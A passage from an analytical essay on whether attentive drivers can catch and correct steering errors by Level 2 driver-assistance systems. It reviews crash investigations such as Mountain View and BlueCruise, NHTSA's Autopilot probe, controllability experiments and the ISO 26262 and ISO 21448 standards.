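These numbers are invented, and others would give different results. If the harm of a late override is set at 10,000 units, which may be more realistic for a head-on crash, the driver should override the improved system after 0.6 s as well. But at a *p* of 0.05%, the driver makes about 2,000 needless overrides for each necessary one, and might prefer to drive by hand.

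The view ahead can matter more than any of these figures. If the driver sees an oncoming car close by and nothing in the way in their own lane, there is almost no good reason for the car to move left, and 18 cm may be plenty for the driver to recognise the mistake. The decision is hardest when something out of sight could justify the manoeuvre, such as a pothole hidden by the car in front.

In Mole and colleagues' simulator experiment, drivers took over before the error began in 2.5% of trials. A false alarm had almost no consequences for them. On a real road, false alarms can have more serious consequences and errors are much rarer, which are both reasons to expect drivers to wait longer before taking over.

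### Crashes with eyes on the hazard

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation expectation mismatch*, found that some drivers crash into an obstacle they are looking at, even with their hands on the wheel. Their study tested automation that failed to act, not automation that made a wrong input. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalysed two of the study's experiments, in which 76 people supervised a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg. A safety driver in the back seat was controlling the car, so the automation was only simulated.

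The researchers told participants to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and gave objects in the lane as an example of what the system could not handle. For 30 minutes the Volvo followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h without trouble. The vehicle in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary obstacle about 60 m ahead, or 3 s away, which was an inflatable car for some participants and a garbage bag for others. Participants had already glimpsed the obstacle from a crest about 11 s before reaching it. The Volvo did not brake or warn them.

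Twenty-one of the 76 participants hit the obstacle. All but one participant had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Nine of the 30 people who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to, so the requirement made no clear difference. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

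Three seconds is at least twice the 1.0 to 1.5 s that surprised drivers typically take to brake, so a lack of time is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation may be that the drivers expected the car to act, as 95% of the 21 who crashed said afterwards. Of the 46 participants who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust.

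The timing of drivers' reactions also suggests that many noticed the obstacle well before they concluded that they would have to act. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same moment, roughly 7.5 s before reaching the obstacle. But the median high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 s before reaching it, compared with 1.9 s for the median low-trust driver. Participants who met the inflatable car showed surprise two seconds earlier than those who met the bag, yet did not steer significantly earlier.

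Pipkorn and colleagues caution that participants rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. They also cite a follow-up by Tivesten and colleagues, which found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead in the preceding half hour. Some of the delay may therefore come from a loss of attention over time, even though these drivers were watching at the end.

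Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes a similar test with a real system, Tesla's Autopilot, and a comparison group who drove the same car by hand. Three of the 20 Autopilot users hit the target and none of the 19 manual drivers did, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.079). The groups differed more clearly in their shortest time to collision, which averaged 1.3 s with Autopilot and 3.8 s without it. Part of that difference might be because Autopilot followed the car in front at its closest setting, while the manual drivers chose their own distance. None of the participants had used such a system before.

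An early enough alert seems to remove the problem. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that no one crashed in the same event when the car issued a takeover request beforehand. The comparison is imperfect because those drivers were using a system that did not require supervision. Still, it supports the view that the drivers who crashed could have avoided the obstacle but did not realise they had to.

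These results may not carry over to wrong inputs, and Pipkorn and colleagues say that steering failures might be different. When the wheel turns abruptly, a driver who is holding it may steer against it by reflex, without having to recognise the error. A user of Tesla's FSD Beta, interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, says that if the system jerks the wheel while your hands are on it, you disengage it automatically. But a smooth lane change into oncoming traffic does not jerk the wheel, and the same reflex could cancel a swerve that the car was right to make. The failure to act in Victor and colleagues' study also came with a visible obstacle, which a wrong input does not always do.

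### Surprise, confusion and the driver's mental model

Researchers call it an automation surprise when a system does something its operator did not expect. The operator's expectations depend on a mental model, which is a working idea of what the system can do and why it acts as it does.

*Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026), a study of people's emotional responses to unexpected behaviour by in-vehicle systems, distinguishes surprise from confusion. Both are responses to something unexpected, but surprise is brief because the reason soon becomes clear, whereas in confusion the reason is missing or ambiguous. A driver whose car brakes sharply is surprised if a child then appears from behind a van. If the road is empty, the driver is confused and may start looking for a reason. By the same reasoning, a wrong manoeuvre is likely to cause confusion, and a driver who looks for an explanation has less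 time to correct it.

There is some evidence that a mistaken expectation can delay braking even without automation. In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025) found that drivers in a simulation braked more slowly when their expectations about distractions turned out to be wrong, although they kept their lane more precisely.

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of Level 2 systems published since 2017. It reports that drivers often overestimate what their system can handle and are unsure when to intervene. It advises caution in applying these findings to newer systems that start manoeuvres without requiring the driver's approval. This difference matters because, when the system starts a lane change, the driver has to predict the next few seconds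 from the indicator or the car's movement.

### Reliability, learned software and updates

The US Department of Transportation (2020) describes road tests in which Level 2 cars had an adverse event, usually a problem with lane keeping, about once every 8 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience about four of these a day. If they happened once every 8,000 miles, the same driver would experience one or two a year, which is too few to learn from and may be few enough that the driver stops expecting them.

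A more reliable system is not necessarily more dangerous. The number of errors that end badly is the number of errors multiplied by the share that drivers fail to correct in time. If errors become ten times rarer, drivers are worse off only if that share rises more than tenfold. In the worked example it rose from none to all. But if drivers already fail to correct 28% of errors, the proportion of drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test, the share can rise by a factor of 3.6 at most, so a tenfold improvement must still reduce the number of crashes. An improvement is most likely to make drivers less safe when they caught almost every error before it and hardly ever encounter one afterwards.

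The kind of software a car uses may affect how much sense its errors make to a driver. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested a car whose planning software had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. The software generates several possible paths, scores each for its similarity to what a human would do, and takes the highest-scoring one, with no engineer-written rule for when the car should stop.

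On a private track, professional safety drivers misjudged why this car stopped. It kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone because the software was responding to parked cars nearby, but the driver thought the zone was the cause. When the driver moved the car away from the parked cars, it set off again. At another spot, the car stopped beside a traffic cone because the software was treating the scene as an approach to a stopped vehicle. The driver blamed the cone, but the car stopped in the same place after the researchers had removed the cone.

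A test with a cyclist is more worrying because the car's behaviour hid the fault. The car stopped safely every time, but only because a separate emergency system braked it. The planning software was receiving no information about cyclists and was choosing paths that would have hit the rider. A driver relying on experience alone would reasonably, but wrongly, have trusted the planning software near cyclists. The driver became more cautious only after seeing a display of the concepts on which the software was basing its decisions.

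These are three episodes with one company's software, and the first two involved needless stops, not swerves. Kenny and colleagues also found in a follow-up survey that explanations of the car's behaviour improved the understanding of 27 out of 30 people with no special expertise. Software built on handwritten rules can be baffling too, but an engineer can state the rule and put it in the owner's manual.

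Over-the-air updates, which change the car's software remotely, can also make a driver's past experience a less reliable guide to how the car will behave. Suppose the car passes through the same junction 500 times in a year without an error. A standard statistical bound then puts its error rate there below about 1 in 167, with 95% confidence. If the manufacturer issues a new version every two months, the driver sees only about 83 passes with each, which raises the bound for any single version to about 1 in 28. The older passes still count if the update did not change the car's behaviour at that junction, and the update may even have removed an error. But the driver usually cannot tell whether the behaviour has changed, because the car and the junction look the same as before.

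### What experience can teach

Drivers can learn where a system fails. Ebadi (2020), in *Improving Drivers' Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, tested a computer-based training programme in which drivers made mistakes in situations that a Level 2 system could not handle, received an explanation and then practised. They later took back control in a simulator more effectively than drivers who had read the user manual or received placebo training. Reading or hearing about a limit may be less effective than experiencing it. More than a quarter of Victor and colleagues' participants crashed even though they had been told about objects in the lane.

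Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) followed learning over a longer period in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. In two simulator studies, 45 people each completed five 25-minute city drives, a day or two apart. In one study but not the other, the system sometimes reached a limit and issued a takeover request four seconds before switching off. Encountering the limits brought drivers' trust closer to what the system could do, helped them keep monitoring it and improved their interventions.

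Both studies also included silent failures, in which the display continued to show the system as active. The researchers called the drivers' behaviour in these failures alarming because of the number of critical responses, which occurred even though a monitoring system warned participants when they looked away for too long. Failure to recognise the error may not explain all of these responses, because participants had a tablet with games and videos within reach and some may have been using it. Still, practice with announced errors does not seem to prepare drivers fully for silent ones.

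A driver who has learnt that the car handles faded lane markings badly can hold the wheel more firmly whenever the markings fade, and so suspect an error sooner and respond faster. If errors are rare and follow no pattern that the driver can see, the driver will mostly have experienced manoeuvres that went well. The Department for Transport's review found that familiarity generally increases trust. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, after only half an hour of smooth driving, many people expected the car to deal with an obstacle that the researchers had told them it could not handle.

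## Drivers who had time but were not watching

The usual explanation of Level 2 crashes is that the driver had plenty of time to react but was not watching. If that is right, the crashes on public roads are weak evidence for premise 3, and the obvious remedy is to keep drivers attentive. The main support for this explanation comes from two US agencies, the regulator NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules.

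### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot (EA22002) grew out of crashes into emergency vehicles stopped on motorways. In the crashes with video, NHTSA found that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla requires, according to Fortune (2022).

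NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use by the time it closed its investigation of the system in April 2024. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators studied onboard video, crash recorders and data logs for 446 crashes up to August 2022, and relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions for the other 510. In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people.

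The investigators then estimated when the hazard would have become visible to an engaged driver, and measured the time from that moment to the impact. They had enough data to do this for 109 of the frontal crashes.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

In 59 crashes, or 54%, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. These times run to the impact, but the driver has to start braking before then. A car travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 82 m to stop, a distance it covers in 2.6 s at full speed. Five seconds of visibility therefore leaves the driver 2.4 s to start braking. That is enough for most surprised drivers, who take 1.0 to 1.5 s. It may not be enough for someone supervising a Level 2 system, who would take 2.0 to 3.0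 s if the extra 1.0 to 1.5 s that Young and colleagues measured applies. Steering round the hazard allows more time, provided the next lane is clear.

An attentive driver who can see a hazard for ten seconds can almost certainly avoid the crash. If the hazard is visible for only two or three seconds, a driver at that speed may be unable to stop, and for the fastest events NHTSA claims only that a prompt response could have made the crash less severe.

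The agency also examined 135 crashes and found that drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. It concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged. This is a reasonable inference, but pedal and steering logs do not show where drivers were looking. The people who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments would have left similar logs, although nearly all of them were looking at the road.

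A comparison with other crashes strengthens the case for inattention. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) cites an earlier NHTSA evaluation, which found that most crash events leave a driver less than three seconds to detect the hazard and react. Attentive drivers should avoid most hazards they can see for longer than that, so such hazards should be rare in their crashes, but they were common in the Autopilot crashes. The comparison is rough because the two analyses may have measured time differently.

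### Mountain View

Nearly all the crashes in the table began with a failure to act. The crash that killed a 38-year-old software engineer in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 began with a wrong input. He was on his way to work with Autopilot engaged in his Model X. Ahead of him an exit lane split off to the left, and between that lane and his own was a gore, a widening triangle of tarmac that no one is supposed to drive on. It ended at a concrete barrier behind a crash cushion. NTSB reconstructed the approach from the car's data:

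- At 5.9 s before impact, about 170 m from the cushion, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore. It detected no hands on the wheel.
- At 3.9 s, the car was entirely inside the gore. It no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it began to accelerate from 100 km/h towards the 121 km/h that the driver had set.
- The car hit the cushion at 114 km/h. The driver had neither braked nor steered, and no collision warning had sounded.

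The investigators could not establish exactly why the car steered left. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost track of the lane for a moment, or had followed a stronger line on the left of the gore. The line on the right was worn and faded.

Autopilot's steering was wrong, because the car would have stayed out of the gore if the system had kept following its lane. But the driver was probably not watching. A game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use in the last eleven minutes was consistent with playing online. The NTSB's probable cause included both Autopilot steering the car into the gore and the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance on the system.

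An attentive driver would probably have had more than enough time to prevent this crash. The driver could have started braking at 6 m/s² as late as 3.5 s after the steering began and still stopped short of the cushion. Even someone who was puzzled by the movement at first would soon have seen that the car was between two lanes and heading for a barrier.

His own earlier drives support this. The car's data show that Autopilot steered left on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. On 27 February, according to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, Autopilot turned the wheel 6 degrees towards the gore, and a correction of 1.3 degrees in the other direction followed. After the 19 March incident, he texted a friend that the car had nearly made him hit the median again.

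The same driver corrected much the same error twice, then failed to correct it when he was probably playing a game. This is strong evidence that attention matters. However, he knew about the problem by the second occasion at the latest and may have been ready for it. A driver new to the junction might have taken longer to correct the error.

The road layout also helped him. In the fatal crash, the car was completely out of its lane two seconds after it began to steer. The space it moved into was empty, so a correction could still have worked then. If a lorry or a wall had been beside the lane, the same correction would have come after the collision. The Mountain View crash therefore does not show that an attentive driver can correct this steering error wherever it occurs.

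### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024 in which Fords using the system hit stationary vehicles at night without the car or the driver braking. The two crashes killed three people in total.

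In San Antonio, Texas, the driver had a clear line of sight for about 400 m, or 12 s at his speed of 120 km/h. The camera data, which are better evidence of inattention than the Autopilot logs, show that he looked at the road for at most about one of the last five seconds. He otherwise looked mainly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The car had twice warned him in the last 30 seconds to look at the road.

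The stationary car was visible for 12 seconds, but the Ford's driver had less time than that to recognise the danger, because he also had to realise that the car was not moving. NTSB considers that the main clue was the growth of the car's image as the Ford approached. Experiments by Hoffmann and Mortimer in the 1990s suggest that people notice this growth only when the image widens by about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 m wide, approached at 120 km/h, that happens about 140 m away, or 4.2 s before impact. A driver relying on that clue alone would then have 1.4 s to start braking in time to stop, or about 3 s to start steering round the car. The stationary car's lights may have given an earlier clue, and the driver of a Chevrolet that reached the car first did change lanes in time.

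The Philadelphia crash is less informative about attentive drivers. The Ford was doing about 115 km/h in a 72 km/h work zone. Its driver's estimated blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit, and an image from the car shows her holding what looks like a phone. The road layout allowed her to see the stopped cars for about five seconds, but a car ahead of hers may have hidden them for part of that time before it swerved away. NTSB concluded that she had adequate opportunity to respond, but its supporting analysis is of an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit, who would have had nearly eight seconds.

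### Why supervisors stop watching

Psychologists had reason to expect this long before Level 2 cars went on sale. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.

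The half-hour figure comes from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps, and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour of a two-hour session. A road is more interesting to watch than a dial, but a reliable car makes mistakes far less often than Mackworth's pointer made double steps.

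Constant reliability can also weaken monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simulated flying task in which automation monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Participants detected far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, but only if they had other tasks to do at the same time. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently. Supervising the car is a driver's only official task, but using a phone adds another, and the driver may then miss more failures.

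Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions because it can do so faster than a person, or can take more into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens. An operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This applies even to a driver who never looks away, and it is close to premise 3.

Studies on public roads have found that drivers become more disengaged as they get used to a system. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent volunteers cars for a month. By the end, those using a Volvo's lane-centring system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Morando and colleagues (2021) compared Tesla owners' glances just before and after they switched Autopilot off. The owners looked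 at the road less while it was on, and did not make up for this with longer looks ahead.

Fridman and colleagues (2019), however, concluded that drivers did not seem to trust Autopilot so much that their supervision suffered significantly. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they followed 21 Teslas for more than 300,000 miles, about a third of those miles on Autopilot, and examined thousands of occasions when drivers took back control, many in difficult situations.

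These findings are compatible, because drivers can look away more often and still look back at the road when it matters. The owners Fridman and colleagues studied were also early adopters, and their system got into difficulty about every ten miles, so their vigilance may not last as systems improve.

### Is the driver to blame?

Several facts support blaming the Mountain View driver. His car's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and he had to accept on-screen conditions before using its steering. His text message shows that he knew the car had steered towards the median. Drivers also get distracted without automation. In a 2018 survey cited by NTSB, observers estimated that 9.7% of American drivers were using a phone at a typical moment in daylight.

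But the system's design helps to produce the inattention. On the kind of road where the driver crashed, the software allowed him to keep his hands off the wheel for up to three minutes before it gave a visual warning. In the last 15 minutes before the crash, his hands came off several times for more than ten seconds, and the car gave no alert. The NTSB found that this ineffective monitoring had made it easier for him to become complacent and had contributed to the crash. NHTSA also found that drivers had crashed while passing Autopilot's own checks that they were engaged.

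Besides the checks, the agency criticised how Autopilot responded when a driver adjusted the steering by hand. Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it by themselves. A Tesla driver who wanted to stay involved therefore had to keep switching the system back on, which can discourage drivers from steering. The agency also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA described the result as "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

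The studies by Reagan and by Morando found that the same drivers' attention differed with the system on and off, and between their first week and their fourth. This is good evidence that the system influences how well drivers watch, and that inattention is not purely a fault of character. It does not show that Autopilot's design is worse than its rivals', and crash reports cannot settle that either. According to the NTSB, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the national total, but most Tesla crashes come to light because the cars transmit data automatically. Ford, by contrast, learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an online forum.

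Both sides are partly right. The Mountain View driver chose to use his phone in a car that he knew made dangerous mistakes, and the manufacturer could foresee that some drivers would do so. However the law should divide responsibility, blaming drivers one at a time does not improve safety, because it does not change a tendency that most of them share.

### What inattention hides

The frontal crashes in EA22002 are strong evidence that many drivers had time to react and did not use it. They are much weaker evidence of how often a watching driver would fail, because when an attentive driver corrects an error, there is usually no crash to record. The crashes also do not show how many errors leave too little time, because the investigators measured visibility only for hazards in the car's path, and there may be no such hazard before the car makes a wrong input.

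Other crashes in the same investigation developed quickly. In 53 of the 446 that NHTSA studied in detail, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road while Autopilot was steering, and generally left its lane almost immediately. The agency does not say how long drivers had to react in these crashes. An attentive driver might have prevented some of them by slowing down earlier, but may have had very little chance once the car began to slide.

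In another 55 crashes, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of these cars, 43 crashed within five seconds. The agency blames a combination of disengaged drivers and Autopilot's design. But even a driver watching the road could have believed the car was still steering, at least until it began to drift.

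A driver's distraction can also make an uncorrectable error look correctable. If the Mountain View car had made the same movement beside a concrete wall and hit it after one second, the logs would still have recorded no hands on the wheel and no response, and investigators would still have found the game on the phone. They could reasonably have called the driver distracted, but that would not show that he could have prevented the crash by watching. To find out whether attention is enough, researchers have to make a car steer wrongly when they know the driver is watching.

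## Controllability: experiments in which the car steers wrongly

Researchers have made cars steer out of their lanes while drivers supervised them, in experiments on a motorway, in a simulator and on a test track. They wanted to measure controllability, which is the share of drivers who can avoid harm once a given fault has occurred. Every driver on the motorway steered back, but in the simulator everyone using the system ended up in the oncoming lane.

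### Controllability classes and what they affect

Controllability is a term from ISO 26262, an international standard for protecting people from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles*, the third part of the standard, uses four classes:

| Class | Description | Share of people who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
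| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90 to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The share includes anyone whose action could prevent the harm, so an oncoming driver who pulls onto the verge counts as well. The standard assumes drivers are licensed and fit to drive.

Engineers combine the controllability class with ratings for severity and exposure to determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The highest severity rating, S3, covers life-threatening or fatal injuries. The highest exposure rating, E4, covers situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time.

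Suppose a fault in the steering motor could push a car into oncoming traffic, and engineers rate this S3 and E4. A rating of C3 then results in ASIL D, C2 in ASIL C, and C1 in ASIL B. With C0, the standard assigns no ASIL.

Higher ASILs require more engineering. At ASIL D, random hardware faults should cause the dangerous event less than once in 100 million hours of operation, and safety mechanisms should cover at least 99% of the single faults that could cause it. The ASIL C targets are less than once in 10 million hours and at least 97%. A manufacturer that overestimates what drivers can do may therefore also build a car that fails more often.

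### Errors by a system with no fault

A car can steer wrongly even when nothing in it is broken, as may have happened at Mountain View. Its camera and computer can work as specified and still lose track of a lane or follow the wrong painted line.

A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such errors. ISO (2022) attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification is incomplete or that the system does not perform well enough for the conditions it meets. Possible causes include failing to perceive the surroundings correctly and making decisions that differ from what people expect. These causes are especially relevant to machine learning.

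Engineers can estimate how often a component fails per hour. An hourly rate is much harder to estimate for a car mistaking one painted line for another, because this depends on the paint, the light and the roads the owner uses. The failure rates behind the ASILs are therefore hard to apply to such mistakes. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer uses an acceptance criterion, which could be a maximum number of incidents per hour. The cause may make no difference to the driver, however, since a car that drifts left because of a broken sensor can move in the same way as one that has followed the wrong line. The same experiment can therefore test the controllability of both.

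ISO suggests, as an example of how to set a criterion, comparing an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with a gust of wind, which drivers are known to handle, and limiting the system's control authority accordingly. This is sensible when the driver is steering. But in Shen and colleagues' crosswind experiment, drivers took almost twice as long to start steering when a system was driving, so a gust that is harmless in manual driving may not be harmless when the driver is supervising.

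Another example in the standard is a Level 2 motorway system that follows an incorrect path, where harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive and the monitoring camera does not detect this. The example is meant to explain misuse, so it does not imply that attentive drivers are always safe. But a manufacturer that analysed only such cases would be assuming that an attentive driver corrects the path in time, and that assumption needs testing.

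### Drifts towards the shoulder in Phoenix

Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested this assumption on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. All four authors work for BMW, which has an interest in showing that drivers can supervise hands-free systems. An independent institute ran the drives, and the authors declare no conflict of interest.

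Of the 20 participants, eight regularly used Level 2 systems and 12 had never used one. They drove a production car with a lane-keeping system that normally requires hands on the wheel. The researchers switched off the hand detection and changed the displays so that the car seemed to have a hands-free system. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat had a second set of pedals, could grab the wheel and could trigger steering errors with a switch.

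Participants drove at about 105 to 113 km/h. In two of the three automated stretches, each lasting about ten minutes, the safety driver made the car drift towards the right shoulder, first with an urgent takeover request and then without any alert.

Witt and colleagues measured the time from the start of the sideways movement to the driver's first steering input. Videos of two drivers were missing, which left 18. Their responses took between 417 and 1,435 ms and were significantly slower in the silent drift. Regular users were not significantly faster than beginners. No one crashed, came close to crashing or lost control, and the safety driver never had to act before the participant did. Several cars crossed the line with one wheel.

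This is good evidence that attentive drivers can correct a drift of this kind. Some of the responses were faster than the average of 0.69 s for manual drivers in the crosswind experiment, even though these participants first had to put their hands on the wheel. Some participants steered back quickly even though they said afterwards that the system, not they, had been responsible for driving. Witt and colleagues conclude that drivers react instinctively to an immediate threat, whatever they believe about their role.

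The conditions were favourable, though. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and no vehicles or debris were in the way. Selecting attentive drivers is right for testing premise 3, because the premise is about them, but the result does not describe Level 2 drivers in general. The clear shoulder also gave participants room to correct late without harm.

Participants were also partly prepared for the silent drift, because all of them had experienced a drift with a warning earlier in the drive. A driver whose car has kept to its lane for a year has not had that preparation.

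Participants did not always recover without help, either. Witt and colleagues mention "some stabilizing safety driver interventions", partly because some participants reacted very strongly, but do not give the number of interventions. An overreaction would matter more for someone driving alone, without a professional ready to steady the wheel.

### A bend in the Ingolstadt simulator

The bend scenario in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reproduced an error that real cars make. Before building the scenario, the researchers drove a Volkswagen with Travel Assist and a Tesla with Autopilot along a winding country road. Both systems could let the car run into the oncoming lane in tight bends, and they warned the driver only after the car had crossed the line.

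Thirty-two people sat in a shortened Volkswagen Golf on a moving platform. The system steered without a mistake for 8.7 km and then reached a bend with a radius of 190 m. It was limited to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the maximum in Regulation 79, which is enough for that bend only up to about 86 km/h. The car was going faster than that and ran wide. The system neither braked nor steered back, so the error was a failure to act rather than a wrong input.

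One participant did not trust the system and steered through the bend by hand. The other 31 all crossed the centre line. Of these, 29 had their hands on or between their knees. About half of those who crossed had already experienced unwanted braking in the same session, which gave them some reason to doubt the system.

An oncoming car had been visible since the start of the bend. When the participant's car reached the line, the other car was on average 140 m away, and the two would have collided 2.75 s later. A warning appeared 0.35 s after the car crossed the line, too late to have alerted anyone. Thirty people steered without braking, and one steered and braked.

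The researchers timed responses from the moment the front tyre reached the centre line, because participants said they realised they had to act when the car was close to the line or about to cross it. On average, participants first moved their hands 0.37 s after the tyre reached the line, began to steer 0.44 s later, and took another 0.65 s to turn the wheel to its furthest point. The range of 1.18 to 1.74 s quoted earlier for this experiment adds up the researchers' estimates of these three averages, so it covers the time until the wheel reached its furthest point, not when steering began.

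But the car was already drifting before it reached the line. At the system's top speed of 100 km/h, the bend requires a lateral acceleration of about 4.1 m/s². The system had only 3 m/s² available, so the car would accelerate outward relative to its lane at about 1.1 m/s². The preprint of *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* gives the lane width as 3.5 m. From the centre of such a lane, a car 1.9 m wide would reach the line in about 1.2 s, or longer at a lower speed. This suggests that the average participant began to steer at least two seconds after the drift began, which is slower than anyone in Phoenix. The estimate is rough because a real bend tightens gradually and the car may not have been in the centre.

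The researchers' conclusion that drivers could not avoid leaving the lane is too strong. If drivers do not have to respond until the car reaches the line, then by definition they cannot keep it from crossing. They were free to steer when the car first ran wide, but 31 people in a row did not. If drivers reliably fail to act in time, supervision does not work as a safeguard, even if acting in time was physically possible.

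The peer-reviewed version does not report how many drivers avoided a collision, but its figures allow an estimate. On average, participants spent 1.91 s in the oncoming lane (standard deviation 0.37 s), and the time to collision was 2.75 s (standard deviation 0.13 s). The average driver was therefore back in lane 0.84 s before the cars would have met, when they were about 43 m apart. If both times are normally distributed and independent, about 1.6% of drivers would have been too late, which gives an expected 0.5 drivers in a group of 31. So all or nearly all of the drivers probably avoided the collision.

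This depended on where the oncoming car was. If it had been one second closer, then by the same calculation about two thirds of drivers would have been in its lane when it arrived. They might have hurried more in that case, but the researchers believe they were already returning as fast as they could.

Of these experiments, the bend scenario comes closest to demonstrating premise 3, the claim that even attentive drivers sometimes need more time than the error leaves. The evidence is limited because a simulator's steering does not fully match a real car's, and the researchers describe all participants as highly attentive but report no measurements of where they were looking. However, the test was lenient in that participants were between 24 and 46 years old, a range chosen to exclude the slower responses of older drivers.

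### Sudden steering torque on a test track

Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues (2021) tested a more abrupt error in *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*. Sixty-one people drove a Jeep Cherokee on a closed track at up to 110 km/h. The researchers had modified a prototype Level 2 system to work hands-free and made it apply an unexpected torque (turning force) to the steering.

How well drivers recovered depended significantly on whether they had their hands on the wheel. It also depended on the size of the torque and how fast it built up. The results suggest that drivers with at least one hand on the wheel can control errors of up to 1.7 newton metres (Nm) that build up at 5 Nm per second.

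A torque of 1.7 Nm is a force of about 9 newtons at the rim of a steering wheel 38 cm across, roughly the weight of a litre of water. At that rate, it builds up in a third of a second. Regulation 79 allows systems that take up to 50 newtons to override, more than five times as much, so the result applies to a fairly weak push.

The figure applies only to the car that Garbacik and colleagues tested, since the same torque can move another car further. It also does not apply to a smooth but wrong lane change, which a driver may not recognise as wrong.

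### Why the results differ

| | Phoenix highway | Ingolstadt simulator | Test track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20, of whom 18 timed | 32, of whom 31 used the system in the bend | 61 |
| Error | Sudden drift to the right | Running wide in a bend | Sudden steering torque |
| Hands | Off the wheel | Off the wheel for 29 of 31 | At least one on the wheel for the 1.7 Nm result |
| Beside the lane | Clear shoulder | Oncoming car | Closed track |
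| Outcome | All steered back, several after crossing the line | All 31 crossed the line, and probably nearly all avoided a collision | Controllable up to 1.7 Nm |

Much of the difference between the Phoenix and Ingolstadt results comes from how the researchers defined success. Drivers in both experiments crossed a lane line. The BMW researchers counted this as controlled in Phoenix because the shoulder was clear, while the Ingolstadt researchers counted it as a failure because the lane belonged to oncoming traffic. Several Phoenix drivers would have failed if success meant staying in the lane, and most or all of the Ingolstadt drivers would have succeeded if it meant avoiding a collision.

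Under ISO 26262, controllability depends on whether people can avoid harm, which favours counting collisions. But whether a car hits anything depends on what is beside the lane, so a test next to a clear shoulder cannot establish controllability next to a wall. The slowest driver in Phoenix took 1.435 s to react. By the drift formula, with a steering error of 1 m/s² and a correction that builds up gradually to 3 m/s², that driver's car would move about 2 m sideways. That is harmless on a wide shoulder, but it is more than the 1.6 m gap to an oncoming car in the earlier example.

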